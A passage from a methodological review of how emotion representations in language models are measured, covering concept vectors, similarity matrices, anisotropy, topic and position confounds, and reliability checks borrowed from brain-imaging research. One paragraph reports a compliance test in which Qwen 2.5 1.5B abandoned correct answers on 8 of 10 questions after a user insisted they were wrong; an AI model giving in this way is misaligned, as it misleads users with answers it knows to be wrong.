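where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Suppose the activations were random noise that varied equally in every direction. C would then be a constant times the identity matrix, and the correlation between the two readings would be exactly uᵢ · uⱼ, the cosine between the vectors. The agreement would be a perfect 1, although the noise had no emotional content. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, so their readings will rise and fall together on almost any text.

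Real activations don't vary equally in every direction, so the result was not guaranteed. A useful control would apply the same random rotation to all the vectors, which preserves the cosines between them, and repeat the comparison on the same documents. If the rotated vectors also scored about 0.9, the result would depend little on the emotional content of the directions.

The text was also atypical. Hollowell had 47,274 documents but kept token-by-token readings only for those that produced the highest values for some emotion. The comparison therefore used 723 documents, with 831,703 tokens.

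In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) measured the distance between emotions without using concept vectors. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to classify Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with emotions. For every pair of emotions, they trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart from the model's activations, averaged over the tokens. They used its accuracy on new comments as the distance, so a pair it told apart with 95 per cent accuracy would count as further apart than a pair it told apart with 60 per cent accuracy.

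They then placed the emotions on a flat map that preserved these distances as well as possible, and rotated and rescaled the map to fit human ratings of how pleasant and intense each emotion is. To test whether the fit was a coincidence, they shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times and repeated the alignment each time. The real fit was significantly better than the shuffled ones in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. Most of Mistral's failures were in the early layers, where the emotions were hard to separate.

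This is useful evidence because the text, labels and distance measure all differ from those in the story-based work. Choi and Weber report that the main findings also held with cosine distance. However, a significant fit can leave most of the pattern unexplained. Gemma's average accuracy was above 90 per cent at every layer, so many distances fell in the narrow range between 0.9 and 1. Choi and Weber estimated that about 17 directions effectively share the variation in the distances between Gemma's 20 emotions. Twenty points all equally far apart would give 19, so pleasantness and intensity account for a real but fairly small departure from a map with no structure.

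The selection of comments may matter too, because Choi and Weber built the distances only from comments that the models classified correctly, about 19 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Mistral. The models were also about to name an emotion, which they aren't normally doing when they read ordinary text.

### One map, different readings

Two models can have almost the same map and still give different readings on the same text. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* compared the base and tuned versions of each Gemma model on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. It computed the cosines between the tuned version's emotion vectors and the activations of both versions, then averaged them over the dialogues to get one anchor profile with 171 entries for each version.

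Before centring, the profiles of the two versions correlated above 0.996 at every size. Much of that came from the average activation of each model, which contributes to the readings whatever the dialogue is about. After the study subtracted that average, the results were quite different:

| Model size | Correlation of base and tuned profiles, uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.9967 | 0.833 |
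| 9B | 0.9993 | −0.121 |
| 27B | 0.9987 | 0.954 |

At 9B, the maps of the two versions agree at above 0.99, but their centred readings are not positively related. A few directions with very high variance caused the disagreement.

The exact value of −0.121 probably means little. If the study computed the average from the same 500 dialogues, as its description suggests, the centred activations add up to zero, and so do their projections on every emotion vector. The averaged cosines then differ from zero only because each cosine divides a projection by the length of its own activation. Comparing the two versions dialogue by dialogue would be a better test.

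If readings differ after a model is trained to be an assistant, the difference may reflect a real change in the model rather than an error. This training should change how the model responds to some texts, and a fixed map is useful because it can show such changes. Hollowell cites a comparison of this kind in Claude, where emotion readings from before and after the training correlated at 0.83 on neutral scenarios and 0.67 on challenging ones.

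Another problem is that the highest single-token readings often fall on tokens with no emotional meaning. For each emotion, Hollowell found the token with the highest reading in the full collection of documents. For 90 of the 171 emotions, it was a number, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token, a digit in a placeholder that had replaced somebody's name. Among the top documents, 148 contained the emotion's name, but the highest reading fell on that word in only 9.

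The passages around these peaks were generally emotional, so the vectors did find relevant text. Hollowell notes that models may also summarise emotional content at names and punctuation, so a peak there isn't necessarily a mistake. But the highest readings often failed to separate "joyful" from "jubilant", which the map does separate, and the map's fine detail is of little use for identifying a state if the measurement can't resolve it.

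### Whose emotion it is

Suppose the girl in the story is grieving while the bus driver is cheerful. A map that contains both emotions doesn't show which person feels which.

Sofroniew and colleagues found separate vectors for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion using dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, in which they varied the two parties' emotions independently. They computed four sets of emotion vectors, using either the human's or the assistant's turns and sorting the dialogues by either party's emotion. The vectors for the human's emotion on the human's turns were very similar to those for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns. The two sets for the party who wasn't speaking also resembled each other.

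A small example shows how present-speaker and other-speaker vectors can be at right angles and still have the same similarity matrix. Let the vectors for the present speaker be

sad = (1, 0, 0, 0), afraid = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)

and those for the other speaker be

sad = (0, 0, 1, 0), afraid = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)

The cosine between "sad" and "afraid" is 0.6 in both sets, but the cosine between any vector in one set and any vector in the other is 0. The two sets have identical similarity matrices, so nobody could tell which set a matrix came from.

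The activation (0, 0, 2, 0) has strength 2 along "sad" for the other speaker and 0 along "sad" for the present speaker. Here we can tell whose sadness the model represents from activation strength, but not from the similarity matrix. An anchor profile could also show this, but only if the anchors include both speakers' vectors. With the present speaker's vectors alone, every entry would be 0, and we might wrongly conclude that the model represented no emotion.

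The two sets of directions aren't specific to particular characters. Sofroniew and colleagues got very similar vectors when they renamed the parties "Person 1" and "Person 2". The girl's grief would therefore appear along one set while she speaks and along the other while someone answers her.

### The same emotion in different words

If a similarity pattern identifies an emotional state, it should give similar results for texts that convey the same emotion in different ways. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested this in base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

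One set had 80 texts from people describing their experiences, with explicit phrases such as "I was devastated". The other had 96 short vignettes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without emotion words. One vignette shows grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and a small urn. Both sets covered the same eight emotions, including grief, rage and terror. Keeman asked the models to name the emotion in each text and recorded the activation at the colon just before the answer.

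The table's second column gives the average cosine between a text from one set and a text from the other when both have the same emotion, and the third gives the average when their emotions differ. The last two columns use the silhouette score, which compares how close each text is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. The score is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are compact and well separated.

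| Model | Same emotion | Different emotions | Gap | Grouping by emotion | Grouping by text set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.956 | 0.945 | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 0.887 | 0.780 | 0.107 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.015 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 0.956 | 0.958 | −0.002 | 0.038 | 0.133 |

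The tuned Llama-3-8B is the only model in which a text about grief is clearly more similar to a differently written text about grief than to one about rage. In the other four models, there is hardly any difference. Four of the six models, including the base Llama-3.2-1B, group the texts more by the set they came from than by emotion. Tuning doesn't explain the exceptions, since it strengthened the grouping by emotion in Llama-3-8B and weakened it in Gemma.

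These differences are small, and some of the figures are uncertain. Keeman gives the gap for the base Llama-3-8B as 0.011 in one table and 0.001 in another. The cosines are also so high overall that a component shared by all the texts may hide differences between emotions.

The two sets were written by different people, in different styles and about different events, and they also differ in their use of emotion words. Any of these differences could explain the grouping by text set, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. Keeman controlled the subject matter better within the vignettes, where each emotion appeared in three settings. Grief, for example, came from a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. If the activations reflect grief itself, those for the grief vignettes should resemble each other more than they resemble those for vignettes about other emotions.

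None of the 48 tests of this (one for each emotion in each model) remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Grief came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.006 in the tuned Llama-3-8B and 0.004 in the base Gemma. But with only four vignettes per setting, or twelve per emotion, the tests had roughly a 20 to 40 per cent chance of detecting differences of the size Keeman observed for most emotions. The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence that there is no pattern. Keeman estimates that an adequate test would need about three times as many vignettes.

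### Pattern and strength on the same text

None of these studies compared the similarity pattern with activation strength across several wordings of the same sustained input. The earlier experiments on long texts by Lu and colleagues, Zhang and Zhong, Lampinen and colleagues, and Ono Filho did not either. None of this work gives direct evidence on whether the pattern reveals a lasting state better than activation strength does.

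Keeman comes nearest, having applied both a comparison of similarities and a set of linear classifiers to the same short texts. Like activation strength, the classifiers use weighted sums of an activation's entries. Keeman trained them on the texts with emotion words and tested them on the vignettes, where they scored between 0.81 and 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With the training and test texts swapped, they scored 0.92 to 0.96.

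So information about the emotion carried over from one set of texts to the other in all six models, including those whose overall similarities mostly followed the text set. The weighted sums did better than the cosines, but the comparison was uneven. The classifiers learned from labelled examples which directions mattered, while the cosines between whole activations also included everything else that differed between the texts, such as style and subject.

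A fairer comparison would use the same emotion vectors to measure both the strength along one vector and the profile across all of them. Keeman didn't compute such profiles. The texts were also only a few sentences long, and the models had to name the emotion immediately afterwards, so the experiment couldn't test whether a state lasts through later, unrelated text.

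## Measurement errors that create or hide a pattern

In four of the five models in Keeman's table, activations for texts about different emotions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.94 or more. Values that high usually come from anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in nearly the same direction, which can hide a real pattern. A false pattern can also appear, for example because neighbouring passages resemble each other whether or not the model is in a lasting state.

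### A few very large entries

A large component shared by all activations makes every cosine high, as when we added (10, 0) to four vectors. In language models, much of that component often lies in a few very large entries. If those entries vary a little between texts, centring doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for a sad text and −1 for a happy one. The second is very large and depends on whether the text ends in a full stop or a quotation mark.

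| Text | Activation | Centred | Centred, then divided by each entry's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, full stop | (1, 100) | (1, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Sad, quotation mark | (1, 90) | (1, −5) | (1, −1) |
| Happy, full stop | (−1, 100) | (−1, 5) | (−1, 1) |
| Happy, quotation mark | (−1, 90) | (−1, −5) | (−1, −1) |

With the original activations, every cosine is above 0.999, so the dissimilarity matrix is almost all zeros. After centring, the texts form clear groups by punctuation rather than emotion. The two texts that end in a full stop have a cosine of 0.92, while the two sad texts have one of −0.92. Dividing each activation entry by its standard deviation gives emotion and punctuation equal influence, and deleting the second entry leaves only emotion.

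A simple check is to calculate how much of each squared distance comes from the largest few entries, then recompute the matrix without them. If the pattern disappears, it depended on those entries. They might still carry the signal we want, so we would need to find out what makes them vary.

Centring, or subtracting a mean activation, is enough when the large entries are nearly constant. Gemma 3 models have a few activation entries far larger than those in comparable models. In experiments from July 2026, researchers told models to think about a word while copying an unrelated sentence, and measured the cosine between that word's concept vector and the activations. The Gemma results were very noisy until the researchers subtracted a mean activation. They computed this mean from 50 copying prompts with no word to think about, so it contained no information about the concept. The other two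 model families, Qwen3 and Tulu 3, didn't have this problem.

Correlation distance has a related weakness. *Explaining the Human Visual Brain Challenge 2019* (2019) gives the example of two images, one with the value +1 for every feature and the other with −1. Correlation distance misses this difference because it subtracts each vector's own mean, which leaves only noise to compare. If we add features that are zero for both images, the correlation becomes −1 (ignoring noise) and the distance reaches its maximum, even though the added features tell us nothing about either image. A very large entry with the same value in both vectors instead pushes the correlation towards 1.

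### An unreadable matrix among twelve models

A Gemma model also stood out in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), which compared base and tuned versions of models from six families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models read short passages that each conveyed one of 20 emotions or a neutral mood, which Jeong counts as a twenty-first emotion. For each emotion, Jeong averaged the activations at the last token of its passages and subtracted the average over all 21. These vectors give 210 pairwise cosines per model, and Jeong compared models by the Spearman correlation between their cosines.

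The tuned versions of five of the families correlated closely, at 0.74 to 0.92 across the ten pairs, with the highest correlation between two generations of Llama. Base and tuned versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 to 0.99.

The emotion similarity matrix of the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those of all other models, including its own tuned version. Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine between activations for twenty short neutral sentences, and found 0.997 for this model and at most 0.854 outside the Gemma family. The tuned Gemma had an anisotropy of 0.982, and its matrix correlated at 0.53 to 0.63 with those of the five other tuned models. Jeong concludes that noise dominates the base model's matrix, so its low correlations are not evidence that it represents emotions differently.

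Eleven similar low correlations amount to little more than one observation, because the other matrices resemble each other. A matrix that correlates at 0.2 with one of them will probably correlate at about 0.2 with most of the rest.

Anisotropy also can't be the direct cause, because subtracting the average over the 21 emotions removes any component they all share. Large entries that vary between passages, as in the punctuation example, may be the cause. The cosines in this model's matrix were more than twice as spread out as those in any model outside the Gemma family. We would expect a wide spread if one or two entries dominated, because the cosines would then move towards 1 and −1.

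Rounding is another possible cause. Jeong ran the models with 16-bit numbers, which come in steps of 8 between 8,192 and 16,384. Rounding could shift an entry in that range by up to 4, which might exceed the difference between two emotions. The calculations for the base Gemma broke down completely from about layer 12. Jeong took its vectors from layer 9, but acknowledges that some of the extreme anisotropy may come from limited precision. Running the model with 32-bit numbers would test this.

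Jeong's rule for choosing the layer may not have helped separate the emotions. Jeong used the layer where the average cosine among the 21 vectors was lowest, assuming that the emotions were furthest apart there. But that average can never fall below −0.05, and centred vectors of similar length always come close to this limit. If ten emotions pointed one way and eleven pointed the opposite way, the average would be −0.048, nearly the lowest possible, even though the emotions within each group could not be told apart.

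Jeong first tried to correct the matrices for anisotropy with

D′ = (D − (1 − anisotropy)) / std(D)

where std(D) is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries. This had no effect on the correlations between models, and it couldn't have had any. The Pearson correlation already subtracts each list's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so

corr(a + bx, c + dy) = corr(x, y)

for any positive b and d. The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the entries, which the correction doesn't change either.

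An effective correction has to change the activations before we compute the distances, for example by removing the directions in which they vary most. Jeong didn't try this. He recommends reporting anisotropy alongside every correlation and treating the result as unreliable when anisotropy is above about 0.95. The threshold is rough because no model in the study had an anisotropy between 0.854 and 0.982.

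### Matching maps and opposite behaviour

Jeong also used the maps to ask whether models that behave differently represent emotions differently. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B behaved in nearly opposite ways on two tests of compliance. In the first, a user spent five turns insisting that a correct answer was wrong. Qwen gave in on 8 of 10 questions and Llama on 2. The second tested whether the models followed instructions about form, such as replying in exactly three sentences. On the tasks each model was able to do, Qwen scored 0.61 and Llama 0.85.

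The models' emotion maps still agreed at 0.81, close to the five-family average of 0.83. Jeong infers that the differences in compliance arise later, in how each model uses the representation.

I think a weaker conclusion is safer, because nobody measured emotion vectors while the user was insisting. Qwen might have had a high "nervous" reading and Llama a low one, even with the same map in both. The comparison also covered only one pair of models, with at most ten tasks per test. Still, the result shows that a close match between maps does not guarantee similar behaviour.

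### How the extraction method and precision change the map

Jeong's main analysis obtained vectors from passages that the models read. An earlier study by Jeong had obtained them from stories that the models wrote, and had stored the weights of two larger models as 8-bit numbers to save memory. The new study compared several versions of the procedure in those two models:

| What differed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
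|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories, both with 16-bit numbers | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings for writing stories, both with 16-bit numbers | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, with the same settings for writing stories | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Reading with 16-bit numbers or writing with 8-bit numbers | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The eight settings included the number of prompts, the token and layer the activation came from, and the average to subtract. The paper is inconsistent about the second row. According to one description, one of the row's two procedures used 8-bit numbers, but then the second and third rows would be the same comparison with different results. According to a figure caption, both procedures used 16-bit numbers, which makes more sense.

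These results suggest that two researchers could both "extract emotion vectors from generated stories" and get unrelated maps, though much of the disagreement may be noise. In the procedure with matched settings, each model wrote ten stories from each of five prompts per emotion, always choosing the most probable next token. Ten runs of the same prompt should then produce the same story, which leaves about five different stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in Hollowell's study. Jeong doesn't report how closely the maps match when the same procedure is repeated with new stories, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the settings.

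One way to measure the reliability of each emotion's vector is to split the stories in half and compute the vector from each half. The similarity between the two vectors belongs on the diagonal of the similarity matrix. According to *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017), the diagonal should reflect how reliably a condition produces the same pattern, but researchers typically don't estimate it.

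The third row isn't a pure test of precision either, because a small rounding difference can make the 8-bit model generate a different word early in a story and then a different story from there. The vectors would then come from different texts. To isolate the effect of rounding, we would have to run both versions on the same text.

Changing only the precision altered Mistral's map much more than Llama's, but from the last row alone we would think the two models were affected about equally. This is why it's risky to compare results across studies.

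The choice of software library made no practical difference when Jeong read the activations of one Llama model with two libraries. The resulting matrices correlated at 0.99999.

Measurements across a long text are comparable if they all use the same numerical precision, rule for choosing tokens, layer and averaging method. Otherwise, a change in procedure could look like a change in the model's state. Varying one setting at a time on part of the data also helps show whether the pattern depends on that setting.

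### Shared topics and words

All twelve of Jeong's models read the same passages, so their maps may agree because of the words in those passages. This is a serious possibility because Hollowell found that a map made only from starting vectors agreed with one from deep inside the network at 0.88. Jeong's paper also describes several passages per emotion in one place and 21 passages in another. If there was only one passage per emotion, the matrix would compare 21 particular texts. A passage about a funeral and one about a wedding, for example, would be far apart for many reasons besides emotion.

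When topic drives the similarities, items about the same subject, such as hospitals or weddings, form groups in the matrix. The best remedy is to write about every emotion using the same set of subjects, as Sofroniew and colleagues did. A matrix made from starting vectors or word counts then shows how much of the pattern vocabulary alone can produce.

This is harder to arrange in a long story, where the author chooses the subjects. The same problem came up in a brain-imaging study of a narrative, *Neural pattern change during encoding of a narrative predicts retrospective duration estimates*. One reviewer objected that the result might not require memory. Two clips from a radio drama might both have the sound of the ocean and the same people speaking. Listeners might then judge them close together in time, and have similar brain activity during both, just because the clips sound alike. The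 passages after the fire in our story may likewise resemble each other because they all mention the hospital.

### Position and length

*Priors in Time* found an effect of position, which may make the matrix change gradually from the start of the story to the end or appear to split into an early group and a late group. A dull story cut at the same positions is again the right comparison.

Longer passages can look more alike because averaging over more tokens removes more noise. Suppose every token's activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and independent noise with a typical length of 2. The cosine between an average over n tokens and an average over m tokens is then about

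1 / √((1 + 4/n)(1 + 4/m))

When we average activations over each passage, the cosine between two passages rises with their length. It is 0.50 for two passages of 4 tokens, 0.69 for one of 4 tokens and one of 64, and 0.94 for two of 64. If the author writes short sentences before the fire and long ones afterwards, and we average over each sentence, the later sentences will form a block of high similarity even though the shared vector hasn't changed. Using the same number of tokens in every passage avoids this problem.

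### Neighbouring moments

Even with topic, position and length under control, neighbouring passages will tend to have similar activations, because the model reads both against almost the same earlier text. Suppose we take six consecutive passages, with the fire between the third and the fourth, and each step along the text multiplies the similarity by 0.8:

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
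| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1 |

The fire has no influence on these numbers, yet pairs on the same side of it have an average similarity of 0.75, and pairs on opposite sides 0.53. If we convert the similarities to distances and correlate them with a hypothesis matrix that has 0 for the same side and 1 for opposite sides, the correlation is 0.68. If we place the fire between passages 2 and 3 instead, the correlation is still 0.58, so we would find a "state" with this test almost anywhere we placed the fire.

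A gap in the sample makes the blocks obvious. If we took only passages 1 to 3 and 11 to 13, similarities within each group would still be 0.64 or 0.80, but similarities between the groups would be 0.07 to 0.17.

A better test compares pairs that are the same distance apart. If the fire matters, passages 3 and 4 should be less similar than passages 2 and 3 or passages 4 and 5. In the table, all three pairs have a similarity of 0.80. A drop between 3 and 4 could still come from an ordinary change of scene, so the comparison story needs one at the same point.

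Overlapping windows also create similarity. In Ono Filho's analysis, neighbouring windows shared half their tokens, so their averages would have a correlation of 0.5 even if activations at different tokens were independent. Leaving out overlapping pairs removes this part of the similarity.

### Lessons from brain scans

Neuroscientists have studied false patterns of this kind in detail. *Representational structure or task structure* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) examined brain scans from a task with 16 conditions, some of which often came just before certain others. The possible transitions divided the conditions into three groups. The similarity matrix for the orbitofrontal cortex seemed to show the same groups, as if that brain region represented the structure of the task.

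Cai and colleagues then ran the same analysis on random noise. The resulting matrix explained 84 per cent of the variance in the off-diagonal entries of the matrix from the real data.

The false pattern came from the timing of the task. The scanner measures a change in the blood that typically lasts more than 12 seconds after an event, so responses to nearby events overlap. Researchers separate them with a regression,

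Y = Xβ + ε

where Y is the scan data, X contains the expected time course for each condition, β is the activity pattern for each condition, and ε is noise. The regression's estimate of β is

β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The last term is the error. When two conditions have overlapping time courses in X, their errors are related even if the noise is completely random. The similarity matrix then partly reflects the order of the conditions.

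Skipping the regression doesn't solve the problem, because the noise in a brain scan is also similar from one moment to the next. Cai and colleagues analysed scans of resting people as if those people had been doing the task, and still found structure. They calculated the bias to expect from the task's timing and the noise in other people's resting scans. This expected bias explained about half of the variance in that structure.

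Slow drift can also hide a real pattern. In *Mind the drift*, Alink, Walther and colleagues (2015) found that drift in brain activity patterns severely affected estimates of how similar the patterns were, even after they removed trends from each small block of tissue. In their data, the drift obscured information about the orientation of what people saw.

Two brain regions can share fluctuations that have nothing to do with the task. Cai and colleagues describe a study by Henriksson and colleagues in which the matrices of different regions were very similar when they came from the same trials, but not when they came from separate trials.

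One remedy is to compare each pattern only with patterns from a separate scanning run, since the noise in different runs is independent. This removes the false structure on average, but the noise still makes all the similarities too low. Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that estimates the similarity structure directly from the scans, without first estimating a pattern for each condition. It greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it when the signal is very weak.

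A language model has no scanner noise, and earlier text influences its activations as part of how it works. The similarity between neighbouring passages is therefore real, but it is weak evidence that a state lasts. We can still borrow the idea of separate runs by writing many different stories that each contain a fire and comparing passages that come after the fire in different stories. These passages share no neighbouring text.

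Two layers that process the same stories may have similar matrices because of the particular words in those stories. Computing the emotion vectors from one set of stories at layer 10 and a different set at layer 20 would remove that source of agreement.

### Different features, same matrix

A matrix can also be free of all these errors and still mislead us about what the model represents. Suppose one model represents only how pleasant a text is, and another represents only how many exclamation marks it contains:

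| Text about | Pleasantness | Exclamation marks | Exclamation marks after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Guilt | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pride | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Joy | 2 | 4 | 1 |

With the original texts, the two models' distance matrices are identical, so they correlate at 1. After we rewrite the texts with the exclamation marks distributed differently, the correlation is −0.64, even though neither model has changed.

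In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call a false match a "mimic effect" and a change in score with new test items a "modulation effect".

They demonstrated both with image classifiers. One network learned to recognise ten categories in ordinary photographs. Other networks learned from the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position depended on the category. These networks came to rely entirely on the pixel: they classified images perfectly with it and performed near chance without it.

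In one version, Dujmović and colleagues placed the ten pixels so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On images with these pixels, the pixel network's matrix agreed with the ordinary network's matrix almost as well as the matrices of two ordinary networks agreed. The agreement was much lower when the pixels were in other positions or absent.

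They repeated the experiment with recordings from a region of the monkey brain that responds to objects, replacing the pixel with a small patch. A network that relied on the patch matched the recordings as well as one trained on ordinary images did.

An obvious objection is that they used the target matrix to place the pixels and patches, and real images are unlikely to be arranged so conveniently. Their last experiment partly addresses this. They arranged the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, with living things close together and far from objects, and faces closer to each other than to bodies. The resulting network matched human brain scans as well as an ordinary network did, while one with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

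Different features of real objects often follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses any of these features could produce a similar matrix. The same may be true of emotions, since texts about grief and guilt probably share more vocabulary and typical events with each other than with texts about joy. A match with human ratings of emotion therefore doesn't show which of these features a model uses. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that such confounds explain any published result.

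*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in the inputs can allow many representations to serve the same function but have different similarity matrices. In the networks it studies, training could cause drift from one of these representations to another, changing the matrix. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it reads, so this kind of drift can't explain a change in the middle of a story, but it could make two separately trained models look more different than they are.

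Some researchers would say that there is no mimic effect. On one philosophical view, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same pattern of relations represent things in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues respond that the match can still disappear with different test items, and that researchers usually also want to know which features a system uses.

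Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen defend similarity matrices for a different reason. A matrix ignores how information is distributed across individual cells, and they consider this useful because a later stage of processing may be able to use the information however it is distributed. Dujmović and colleagues agree about the cells, but point out that the matrix also discards which properties of the input the information concerns. This second omission seems to me more serious for identifying a state, since we need to know whether the passages after the fire resemble each other because of the girl's loss or because they all mention the hospital.

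Dujmović and colleagues still think the method is useful, particularly for comparing a system's matrix with matrices that researchers derive from explicit hypotheses. They recommend using more varied datasets and running experiments that change one feature at a time. For the story, we could set the scenes after the fire in the girl's school instead of the hospital, or keep the hospital and let her brother recover.

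## Testing reliability and validity

A reading is reliable if we get the same result when we measure again, and valid if it measures the state we think it measures. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is reliable but not valid, because its reading doesn't depend on the temperature. Moving the later scenes from the hospital to the school would test validity by showing whether the reading depends on the girl's loss or on the setting.

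To test reliability, we have to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the fire scene or the set of stories used to build the concept vectors, and see whether the reading stays the same. Running the same story twice doesn't test this, because a language model's activations will be the same apart from rounding.

### Splitting and resampling the texts

One common test is to split the data in half, compute a dissimilarity matrix from each half and correlate the two, as in MRC CBU's workshop slides. With 1,200 stories per emotion, each half would have 600. Fewer stories mean more noise, so the correlation r between the halves understates the reliability of the full set. If the noise in the halves is independent and equally large, the reliability of the full set is

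2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.64 between halves would thus mean a reliability of about 0.78 for the full set.

The result depends on how we split the stories. In a random split, both halves contain stories about the same subjects by the same writer, so a pattern that comes from those subjects will repeat in both. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a harder comparison in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* For three models that take both images and text, they made vectors for six emotions from seven sources: three sets of generated stories, two collections of photographed faces, generated portraits and generated scenes.

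The similarity patterns had a median correlation of 0.95 between two models using the same source, but only 0.66 between two sources used with the same model. In one photograph collection, disgust was closer to happiness than in the other sources, where it was more often near anger. Six emotions give only 15 distances, so individual correlations are uncertain. Still, a researcher who used only one source would probably have overestimated how reliable the pattern is.

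Resampling the texts (drawing them again at random, with repeats allowed) gives a margin of error. Hollowell's follow-up study resampled stories but kept all 171 emotions in every draw, so its margin of error applies only to those emotions.

For a claim about emotions in general, we have to resample the emotions as well. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* simulates what happens otherwise. Two accounts of brain activity fitted equally well across 1,000 conditions, but each simulated experiment used only a small sample of them, in which one account will usually fit slightly better by chance. Tests that allowed only for differences between people counted this chance advantage as a real difference, and did so more often as the number of people grew. With 40 people, the false-positive rate was 60 per cent instead of the intended 5.

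Adding more stories about the same six emotions could mislead us in the same way, because the error bars would shrink around a result that might not hold for a seventh emotion. Resampling the conditions (here, the emotions) kept false positives below 5 per cent and estimated the uncertainty accurately with about 40 or more conditions. If a draw includes the same emotion twice, we should leave out the distance between the two copies, because it is zero in every matrix.

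### The noise ceiling

Suppose a hypothesis matrix correlates at 0.6 with a matrix from a model's activations. To judge that score, we need to know the noise ceiling, which is the highest score any hypothesis could reach given the noise in the data. A score of 0.6 leaves very little to explain if the ceiling is 0.62, but a lot if the ceiling is 0.95.

Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling in brain data from the differences between people. For an upper estimate, they correlate each person's matrix with the average over everyone. This is too high because the average includes that person's own noise. Leaving the person out of the average gives a lower estimate, which is too low because an average over a limited number of other people is still noisy.

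With a language model, separate sets of texts can take the place of people. Suppose we have five sets, and the matrices from any two correlate at only 0.64 because of independent noise. The true matrix would then correlate with each of them at √0.64, or 0.8. The two estimates would be about 0.75 and 0.84, one below the true value and one above it.

Some researchers divide each score by the ceiling to correct for noise. This is risky when the ceiling is low, since a score of 0.10 becomes 0.67 with a ceiling of 0.15 but 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.25. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* shows the ceiling next to the uncorrected scores instead.

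The same calculation can test whether a pattern is stable over time. *Stability of motor representations after paralysis* calculates the ceiling across repeated brain-computer interface sessions by comparing each session's matrix of distances between fingers with the average over the other sessions. For a long story, we could compute a matrix from the same fifty test sentences at each of ten stopping points and compare each matrix with the average of the other nine. A score well below the rest would suggest that the pattern had changed at that point.

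The paralysis study also used a regression to predict each squared distance, with the finger pair, the session number and the run within the session as predictors. Because the regression has a single slope for session number, it can show that all the distances grew or shrank together, but it could miss a rearrangement in which some grew while others shrank. It therefore can't replace the comparison of matrices.

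A high ceiling is not evidence of validity. For example, if the sad stories in every set take place in hospitals, the similarity between hospital scenes will recur in every set and raise the ceiling.

### Distances that don't grow with noise

Noise makes measured distances less precise and, on average, larger. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) explains this with two identical activity patterns. The true distance between them is zero, but noise makes the measured patterns differ, and the square of any difference is positive.

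Suppose we average the activations for emotion i over nᵢ texts and those for emotion j over nⱼ texts. In the simplest case, where activations vary from text to text independently and by the same amount in every entry, the squared Euclidean distance between the averages comes out on average as

true squared distance + Pσ² (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ)

Here P is the number of entries in an activation and σ² is the variance of each entry. With 4,000 entries, a variance of 1 and 100 texts for each emotion, noise adds 80 to the squared distance. If the true squared distance is 40, we will measure about 120, and two thirds of that is noise.

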